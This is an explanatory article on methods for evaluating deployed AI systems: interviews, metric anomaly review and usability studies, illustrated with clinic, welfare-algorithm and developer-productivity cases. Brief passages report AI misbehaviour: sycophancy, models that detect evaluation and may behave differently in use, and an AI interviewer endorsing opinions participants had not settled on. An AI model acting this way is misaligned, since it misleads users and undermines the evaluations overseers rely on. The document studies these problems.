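# Evaluating deployed AI systems with interviews, metric anomaly review and usability studies

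## The three methods and what they look for

A *deployed system* is an AI model together with its interface, instructions and infrastructure, in use by real people. Evaluating one means finding out how it behaves and how it affects people. Evaluators commonly interview people about it, look for unusual patterns in its operational metrics, or watch people attempt tasks with it.

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website to triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care. A patient types in symptoms and answers some questions. The chatbot then gives self-care advice, books an appointment or escalates the conversation to a nurse. After four months, the clinic wants to know how well the chatbot is working.

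An interviewer talking to one of the clinic's nurses might hear that older patients play down their symptoms when they type, and that the nurse regularly phones some of them back. Nobody asked for those calls, and no system logs them. The clinic's weekly chart shows that escalation rates stayed between 11% and 13% for three months, then dropped to 8%. In a usability study, researchers asked a 70-year-old volunteer to report tightness in the chest. The screen recording shows him typing that it is probably nothing, failing to find a place to mention his heart tablets, and settling for the self-care advice.

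These could all come from the same fault. But the nurse doesn't know how many patients it affects, the chart doesn't show why the drop happened, and the recording covers only one man with a made-up complaint.

### The methods and their neighbours

Most interviews of this kind are *semi-structured*, meaning the interviewer sets the topics beforehand and chooses follow-up questions during the interview. *Interview study* (2020), one of the UK government's guides to evaluating digital health products, suggests preparing a few important questions, revising them based on early interviews, and recruiting until extra interviews yield nothing new. The interviewee can be any *stakeholder*, meaning anyone who operates the system, is responsible for it or is affected by its outputs. Much of what interviewees say is *self-report*, a person's own account of their behaviour, experience or results. The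 guide warns that interviews can show the range of views but not how common each view is.

*Metric anomaly review* starts with a *monitoring metric*, a number computed repeatedly from the system's operation, such as the error rate or the share of replies that users mark thumbs-down. Evaluators compare new values with a *baseline*, the metric's usual level and normal variation, by eye or with a statistical test. Most of the work is finding out what caused a departure from the baseline. Evaluators often split the traffic into *segments*, such as users of one device type, language or software version, to see where the change occurred. The clinic's drop to 8% might come from a software update, or from a newspaper article that sent many healthy people to the website.

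In a *usability study*, people attempt assigned tasks with the system while researchers record what happens. Participants may *think aloud*, saying what is on their minds as they work. The UK government's *Usability testing* (2020) recommends a clear success criterion for each task, one person to run the session and another to take notes. Groups are usually small. The main limitation the guide gives is that people completing a task in a controlled setting may not behave as they would at home. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing in less controlled settings. One team, developing an app to encourage men in rural South Africa to test for HIV, held its sessions in the researchers' car or in public places. The team saw participants miss a "next" button or skip important content.

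An *offline evaluation*, one of several similar sources of evidence, tests a model on prepared inputs with no live users. The clinic could run 500 written case histories through its chatbot and compare the results with doctors' answers, but a doctor's case history would mention the heart tablets, which a patient might not.

An *A/B test* randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their metrics. The UK government's *A/B testing* (2020) describes a large, related experiment in which Senderey and colleagues compared nine wordings of a text-message reminder across 14 Israeli hospitals and 161,587 reminders. Non-attendance was 21% with the old wording and 14% with a message about the harm that no-shows do to other patients. Because the wordings were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the wording caused the difference. The experiment measured only attendance, and the team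 noted that it could not assess other outcomes, such as whether the guilt-laden message left patients less satisfied.

*User reports* are unsolicited complaints and other feedback. Some end up in public incident databases, which Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* as collections of discrete incidents that outsiders submit. People who submit user reports select themselves, rather than being chosen by an interviewer. The UK government cautions in *Design your evaluation* (2020) that people who leave app reviews may not represent most users.

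The methods also differ in the access they require. Anyone can interview users of a public chatbot or watch them use it, but reviewing its metrics requires data that the operator or developer holds. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have released high-level usage statistics, but disclosure remains limited overall, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### Harm and unexpected behaviour

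Evaluators look for two things that are easy to confuse, harm and unexpected behaviour. Unexpected behaviour is behaviour that the system's developers or operators neither intended nor predicted.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or it may be disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". Because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, a system can cause an incident while working exactly as designed. Suppose the clinic's doctors set the chatbot to escalate fevers only from 39°C. A patient on immune-suppressing drugs reports 38.4°C, gets advice to rest, and ends up in hospital with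 an infection that a nurse would have caught. The chatbot followed its rule, and the escalation chart would show no departure because the rule was there from the first day and its effects are part of the baseline.

A model's behaviour can also be odd without hurting anyone. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, an unintended habit that the company traces in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI says a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming, and it reports no injury to anyone. The company investigated anyway and found a fault in how it trained its models, which is a good reason to investigate harmless oddities.

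### Four properties of a harm

Whether a method can detect a harm depends a good deal on how often the harm occurs, how soon it appears, whether the user notices it and whether the victim is a user.

A usability study with twenty participants would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. A service with a million conversations a month would produce about a hundred instances, but they would shift an overall rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so they would not show up on a chart unless somebody had thought to count that specific harm. Interviews with staff are more likely to uncover it than interviews with patients, because a nurse who handles hundreds of cases has a chance of seeing a rare one.

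All three methods have trouble detecting effects that take a long time to appear. A usability session ends within hours. Metrics run for as long as the system does, but a product stops collecting data about people once they stop using it, and *Design your evaluation* notes that asking people through the product usually reveals little about lasting effects. Interviewers can ask about last year, but the answers rely on memory. Some slow changes happen in the users themselves, who may start to phrase things differently or check the system's output less.

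Users don't notice some harms. The volunteer with chest tightness might have told an interviewer that the chatbot was quick and reassuring, but an observer who knows the right answer to the task can see the mistake he missed. Ratings don't help detect such harms and may mislead, because users can be pleased by a model that is harming them. One example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

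Finally, the system may harm people who never used it. If the chatbot escalates too many trivial cases, people who telephone the clinic wait longer for a nurse. These callers leave no chat logs, and no researcher would recruit them for a usability study of the chatbot. An interviewer could find them, but only after someone has thought of telephone callers as stakeholders. Some harms are so diffuse that even the people harmed cannot report them. If patients who write in a second language wait six minutes longer on average, each of them knows only their own wait, and the pattern appears when someone compares wait times between language groups.

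### Finding, counting and explaining

An evaluation can aim to find a problem, estimate how often it occurs, or establish its cause. Evidence that serves one aim can be worthless for another. For example, a single recording is enough to prove that a patient can fail to find a place for his medication, but not to estimate what percentage of patients fail.

The UK government's *Choose evaluation methods* (2020) makes similar distinctions. It recommends descriptive studies for finding out how many and how often, qualitative studies such as interviews and usability tests for understanding people's experience, and comparative studies for judging whether a product works. In its example, 30% of people using an anxiety app report after six months that their anxiety problems have gone. This does not show that the app helped, since some people recover anyway. Evaluators would need to compare these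 users with people who did not have the app, ideally in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance (*Randomised controlled trial*, 2020).

The same guide says qualitative studies describe why users stopped using an app, which can mean either the reasons users give or the actual causes. A patient may say they abandoned the chatbot because of a particular feature, but changing that feature might not have kept them.

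The goblin investigation went through all three aims in order. It began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. People found the problem without the help of a failing test or a spiking metric.

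OpenAI then counted the words and found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more after GPT-5.1's release than before, and "gremlin" 52% more. The post does not give the underlying rate, so these relative increases do not show how often users saw either word. OpenAI did not find the prevalence alarming at the time.

Analysts did not find a cause until GPT-5.4, when they split the traffic by the personality setting that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of this, but goblins also appeared without those instructions. OpenAI therefore examined training, where a model receives numerical rewards for desired kinds of output. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward meant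 to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. The evidence fits this conclusion well, though the post reports no comparison between models trained with and without that reward, which would have been a stronger test.

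### Why testing before release is not enough

These methods are needed because testing before release cannot fully show how a system will behave in use. The fullest recent explanation is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which notes that most tests before release take place in controlled environments. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and no test set contains all the ways people will use a system. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in normal use.

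Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation. They count any measurement in that period as "monitoring", whether or not it is continuous, so both interview studies and dashboards qualify. They limit the scope to the system and whatever interacts with it directly, which excludes broader factors such as economic trends. They divide this scope into six categories, which they acknowledge overlap. The clinic examples below are invented.

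| Category | What evaluators measure | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of urgent cases that the chatbot escalates |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Whether patients understand the advice |
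| Security | Weak points open to attack or misuse | Attempts to extract other patients' records |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Handling of health data |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Whether local people put off seeing a doctor |

The categories are based on three workshops and 87 papers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST now calls CAISSI, held the workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees, who proposed categories before seeing the centre's draft. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, which two reviewers sorted by theme. The literature search began with 23 papers, grew mostly through citations and attendees' suggestions, and stopped at June 2025. The report is therefore a good guide to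 what practitioners were worried about that spring, but it includes no test of whether any monitoring method works.

Attendees raised a wider range of difficulties with human factors than with the other categories, and the topic made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature. Rao and colleagues write that this "could signal" that human-factors monitoring is relatively underexplored. They are right to hedge, because the difference depends on who came to the workshops and which papers the search found. The specific complaints are more persuasive than the proportions. Attendees wanted to know who was using a system (children, doctors, people in elder care) and how users' behaviour changed over time. They expected people to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy.

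Part of the shortage may be administrative. One attendee complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects.

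## Interviews with users and other affected people

### Running an interview study

An interview study starts with a list of people who might know something about how the system works in practice. For the clinic's chatbot, this list includes the nurses, patients who followed its advice, patients who gave up halfway, and people who telephone instead. Evaluators who want to find problems should pick people likely to have run into them, such as the nurse on weekend duty or patients who write in a second language. A random sample would represent patients better, but most people in it would have had uneventful conversations.

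Recruiting through personal contacts tends to produce interviewees who resemble one another. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited the interviewees for *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* through their own professional networks and participants' acquaintances, and all 15 were students at one US university.

Nurses may hold back criticism of a chatbot if the interviewer is the manager who bought it. In *AI-Enhanced Virtual Reality Self-Talk for Psychological Counseling* (2025), the interviewer was a clinical psychologist with no earlier relationship with the participants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had built the system they were asking people to criticise.

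The interviewer works from a guide, a list of topics and questions. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, ordered their guide so that students described concrete experiences first, then their feelings, then general reflections. They told interviewers to ask one question at a time, to rephrase anything the student misunderstood, and to accept a refusal. Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, distinguish main questions, which every interviewee gets so that answers are comparable, from *probes*, which are follow-ups. Probes depend on the interviewee's answers, so a guide can only give examples of them.

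Questions about specific incidents produce better evidence than questions about opinions. For example, an interviewer could ask a nurse to think of the last patient she phoned back, and then ask what the patient had typed to the chatbot, what made her suspicious and what she did next. Evaluators can check those details against that day's records. They would learn little if the interviewer asked whether the chatbot is reliable and she answered "mostly".

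Guven and colleagues' interview guide covered a time when a student needed academic help and got it, and a time when the student needed help but did not ask for it. The clinic could likewise ask patients about a symptom they never raised with the chatbot, since the logs would not show it.

Suppose the interviewer suspects that patients cannot find where to enter their medicines. A leading question would be "How worried were you when the chatbot ignored your heart tablets?" A patient who hears this learns that the chatbot ignored something and that he should have worried, and a polite patient may agree to both. A better opening is "Please take me through what you typed, from the beginning." If he doesn't mention the tablets, the interviewer can ask near the end which medicines he was taking that day. He may have looked for a place to enter them and failed, or he may never have thought they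 mattered, and these problems need different fixes. Leading questions can also invite praise, as in "How much time does the chatbot save you?", which assumes that it saves some.

After the interviews, analysts *code* the transcripts by attaching labels such as "could not enter medication" to passages, so that they can compare what different people said. Zhang and colleagues had two analysts label the same three transcripts separately and merge their labels into a shared list. The analysts then divided up the other twelve transcripts and reviewed each other's work. The team dropped a possible theme about the quality of the bot's voice, partly because it came from only two participants' comments. That is reasonable when the aim is to describe typical experience, but in a search for harm, two patients describing the same dangerous advice are a reason to look further.

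Analysts can measure how often they agree, but a high percentage may mislead when most items receive the same code. Guven and colleagues' two coders rated how specific each answer was on a five-point scale and gave identical scores 53% of the time. For relevance, their scores matched 93% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.65 for specificity and only 0.37 for relevance. Nearly every answer scored 5 for relevance, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. Codes for rare harms have the same problem. Two analysts who each mark 98% of passages harmless can agree on almost every passage even if they never mark the same passage as harmful.

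The UK government's rule is to keep recruiting participants until extra interviews yield nothing new. This works for common experiences but can miss rare ones. If a harm has affected one patient in 50, a random sample of 20 patients has a two-in-three chance of including nobody it affected. Evaluators also need to apply the rule to each group separately, because twelve nurses who all say the same thing reveal little about telephone callers' experiences.

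### An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google (2020) used interviews and observation to study how nurses in eleven Thai clinics used a deep-learning system. The system examined photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The study was one of the first published on a deep-learning system in patient care. The researchers visited regularly over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

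The researchers also documented how screening worked without AI. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment, though most did not know how to grade the severity of the disease. Beede and colleagues report that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and usually got answers one or two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and heard back within days, occasionally hours. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

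Nurses hoped for benefits that an accuracy test would not measure. They wanted to get better at reading the images themselves, and several wanted support against doctors who dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us," one said).

In use, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set a quality threshold to protect accuracy, but nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they saw no sign of disease, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload every image, so slow internet held up the queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic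 had screened only ten in the first two hours.

As a result, the researchers changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip. They also found benefits, since nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. The interviewees were nurses, so some of the evidence about patients' frustration is second-hand.

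The programme's accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), gives a very different impression. It covers 7,651 patients whom the programme screened at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system was 94.7% accurate and the specialists who double-checked the images were 93.5% accurate, a difference that chance could explain. The system caught 91.4% of cases and the specialists 84.8%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

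The study by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues is strong evidence that the system could read photographs about as well as a specialist. But a clinic with a slow connection could have the same accuracy and a much longer queue. The study excluded people if nobody could photograph either eye. It reports that 31.5% of patients received a referral, but that figure combines people with eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images, so it does not show how many travelled because of a bad photograph. The researchers conclude that large screening programmes must take workflows and local conditions into account.

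### People subject to a system they do not operate

Someone who applies for welfare may have no contact with the model that scores the application, unlike the Thai patients, who sat in front of the camera.

Amsterdam's Smart Check model gave each welfare application a risk score and flagged the high-scoring ones for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants at home, which could delay payments. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly reconstructed the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

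In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) lists the council's objections. Members considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and wrote in their letter that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

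The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Its first model did badly on this measure, so the developers changed how much weight past cases had in training until the gap between nationalities almost closed. They then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the journalists checked the results. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The table combines their findings.

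| Who did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Adjusted model, on past applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Adjusted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing applications that warranted investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam's account is more favourable. It says the model seemed to outperform the old method and raised fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it comes with published data and code. Neither comparison with caseworkers is firm, because the model replaced their screening during the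 pilot and there was no parallel group to compare it with. Some of the change in bias could also be due to chance, since there were so few applications.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. Applications went back to the caseworkers, even though the project had found bias in their decisions too.

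The Participation Council correctly warned of discrimination, but nothing in its objections indicated that the pilot would wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Finding that out required counts for each group. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked. The objection about proportionality would have applied even to a perfectly fair model, and a pilot that measured bias and effectiveness could not have settled it.

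These were consultation meetings before launch, and a council of 15 could hardly represent some 35,000 recipients. Interviews with people whom the pilot had wrongly flagged could have shown how a false alarm affected them. Amnesty International interviewed people in Denmark, where the authorities use algorithms to look for benefit fraud. In an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one interviewee compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun", a fear that a false-alarm rate does not measure.

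### Interviews conducted by AI

Because interviews take so long, most studies include a few dozen people at most. Some researchers and companies now use AI models to conduct them. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such tool, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude.

Researchers first set the study's goals and hypotheses. Claude then drafts the questions and their order, and the researchers edit the draft. Claude interviews each participant by text for 10 to 15 minutes, asking the planned questions and choosing its own follow-ups. Afterward, Claude reads the transcripts to answer the research questions and pick out quotations, while a separate AI tool groups recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one. Researchers at Anthropic check and interpret the output.

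Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on interviews that Claude conducted with 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries, in 70 languages. Anthropic invited users to take part during one week in December 2025, after a trial with 1,250 professionals. When Claude asked how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, 26.7% raised unreliability, 22.3% raised jobs and the economy, and 10.8% raised sycophancy. About 11% had no concerns.

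A study this large allows comparisons that are not possible in ordinary interview studies. 24% of teachers reported seeing signs of "cognitive atrophy", the loss of skills or critical thinking through reliance on AI, compared with 8% of all interviewees. Only 3% of interviewees raised concerns about harm to children and other vulnerable groups, but that is still about 2,400 transcripts that someone could read.

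The study's size does not correct for who chose to answer. With 80,508 interviews, the random error on a figure like 10.8% would be only about a fifth of a percentage point if the sample were random. But the participants were volunteers, and Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who already found AI valuable. Someone who gave up on Claude after bad advice probably never saw the invitation. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic says may have encouraged positive answers. Each session covered hopes, experiences and fears in 10 to 15 minutes, which left little time to reconstruct any one incident.

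Another difficulty is that Claude was interviewing its own company's customers. People may soften a complaint about Claude when Claude is the interviewer, or they may speak more freely because no person is listening. Claude then classified their complaints, and Anthropic's staff chose which quotations to publish, though they included harsh ones, such as a user's statement that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of their family's problems. Outsiders would need to recode the transcripts to find out whether Claude classifies criticism of itself fairly. They can do this for the 1,250 trial interviews, which Anthropic has released.

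Automated coding is least reliable for rare topics. *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (2025) compared how ChatGPT and human researchers coded 30 Japanese interviews about meaningful moments in medical care. ChatGPT was fairly consistent with the researchers on themes that came up in at least 25 interviews. On themes that came up in fewer than nine, both ChatGPT and the researchers were less consistent. Newer models may do better, but even a small error rate matters when there are many interviews. Suppose 0.5% of 80,508 people describe a harm, and a classifier finds them all but also wrongly labels 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 400 real cases and 800 false ones, so someone would have to read the flagged transcripts before reporting a number.

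Studies comparing AI and human interviewers are still small. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a person or a small open-weight model. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text. Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. There was no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, compared with none of the 21 interviewed by a person. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and typing probably made it harder for them to build rapport.

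Zhang and colleagues studied an AI voice interviewer that ran on an OpenAI model from 2025. The system asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with a question contained several, and participants often answered only the first. It also endorsed opinions that participants had not settled on, such as when it told a student that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes". Five of the 15 participants said they were more comfortable or willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged. Some also put less effort into their answers, including one who "didn't feel the need to delve deeper".

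Both teams used models that are now well behind the best, and Zhang and colleagues call their proportions a snapshot of one version. Still, weak follow-up questions are a serious problem when looking for harm, because a vague complaint isn't much use until someone asks what happened. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, considers them most useful when follow-up questions aren't crucial. It also suggests them for sensitive topics such as money or sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer answers that make them look good. Evaluators could use AI to collect many short accounts and then have a person call back anyone who described something alarming.

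### Why a share of interviewees is not a rate of harm

Suppose six of the clinic's 20 nurses mention a patient whom the chatbot wrongly reassured. Evaluators can't conclude from this that the chatbot fails 30% of the time, because all six nurses may remember the same patient, or one of them may have dealt with forty such patients. The interviews don't provide the two numbers needed to calculate a frequency: the number of harmful events and the number of occasions when harm could have occurred, such as all the conversations in a month.

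The wording of a question also affects the answers. Anthropic asked about concerns in terms of how AI *could* develop, so many answers were predictions. In a separate analysis, Anthropic distinguished what people expected from what they had experienced or seen. 18% of interviewees discussed AI displacing people economically, but only 4% had seen it happen. For unreliability, the figures were 37% and 29%. Firsthand experience included watching it happen to others, so two interviewees, such as two teachers of the same pupil, could have described the same incident.

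The share of interviewees who raised unreliability also depends on how Anthropic coded the interviews. It was 26.7% when Claude classified answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when Claude searched the same interviews in full for unreliability that got in the way of good decisions. Neither figure measures how often an AI system gives unreliable answers.

Interviews can also make a harm look rarer than it is, because people cannot report what they never noticed and may remember the rest differently from what the logs show.

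## How far people's accounts match recorded behaviour

People can misjudge what influenced them even seconds afterwards. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly.

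### Why accounts go wrong

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause rather than observing their own minds. In another of their experiments, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' explanations added little to what an outsider would have guessed.

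Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. For example, a patient may say he accepted a chatbot's self-care advice because of its confident tone, when he actually accepted it because the chatbot never asked about his heart tablets.

These experiments don't show how often people's explanations are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They accept that people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. For example, someone who has just been hit by a stranger knows why they dislike the stranger. People also have good knowledge of their personal history, focus of attention, feelings and plans. Although the article became famous, no experimental research programme was continuing its work almost thirty years later, according to *How something can be said about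 Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006).

Ericsson and Simon (1980) made the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can reliably report what they were attending to if asked promptly and specifically. In many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked too late, or asked for something that had never been in the person's mind, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions. Reports can be extremely accurate when the questions are better. In one card-sorting experiment, people's stated choice of where to put a card differed from where they put it on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

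Ericsson and Simon also point out that a person who says they solved a problem in stages may be guessing, but if they name the stages, and the stages fit the solution, they are probably remembering. Leaving out a step is weaker evidence that it didn't happen, partly because people stop noticing steps they have repeated many times. A nurse who has read hundreds of the chatbot's summaries may no longer be able to say which parts she checks.

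Memory is a particular problem when evaluators ask people how a system has changed them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A patient who has slowly become less critical of the chatbot's advice might likewise remember having always trusted it.

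People may also know the truth and prefer not to say it. In Anthropic's trial interviews, 69% of professionals in the general workforce mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, and one fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process". *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at a software organisation, acknowledges that having a staff member as the interviewer may have affected answers. One of its questions also made honesty difficult, because it offered an answer for people who knew the AI policy and followed it but none for people who knew it and didn't.

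A *list experiment* can reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. Participants see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some participants' lists include an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference in average counts between the two groups estimates the share of people it applies to. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method with workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When asked directly, 11% of workers admitted having used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14%, but chance could explain the difference, so there was no clear sign that embarrassment led many workers to deny using AI.

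Sehgal and colleagues found a much higher figure when they examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers: 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the workers surveyed. This difference is too small to explain the gap, because if the survey's weekly users had behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all the workers surveyed would have used AI on a study.

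Forgetting probably explains some of the rest, since AI help appeared in only 1% of the 408 workers' submissions over more than three years. Some workers may not have thought a quick question to ChatGPT counted as help. The records could also be wrong, because an AI classifier decided which submissions had involved help. The workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a single false positive could wrongly record someone as having used AI.

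### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what programmers believed about AI with how long their work took. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

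The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They had expected AI to reduce the time tasks took by 24%, and at the end of the study they believed there had been a 20% reduction, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Those times were also self-reported. Developers logged how long they spent on each task, and the researchers checked the result against screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% using the developers' times and 25% using the recordings. Developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

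The same developers were accurate about how long a task had taken but wrong about how much time AI had saved. They experienced the time a task took and could write it down. To know the saving, they would also have needed to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody did the same task twice. According to Ericsson and Simon, people can't answer this kind of hypothetical question from memory. Assigning tasks by coin flip made it possible to estimate the saving for the group, because it provided similar tasks done without AI.

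It isn't clear why the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the results. Some may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One said that it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Most of the developers kept using Cursor after the study.

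A smaller mistake in the study shows how much a result can depend on one person's memory. Developers reported how many hours they had used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours seemed to be faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected their figure to over 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks to the over-50-hours group cut the group's estimated speed-up from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

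### Why the second experiment was harder to interpret

These results come from experts using early 2025 tools on code they knew very well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

| Developers | Estimated change in time | Confidence interval |
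|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the bigger problem was missing data. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

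The missing tasks were often those where developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved. It believes AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Even logging time had become harder, because some developers now used AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, and did unrelated work while the agents ran. A developer who starts an agent at ten, works on something else and checks the result at noon may not know how many hours to enter, even if they remember the morning perfectly.

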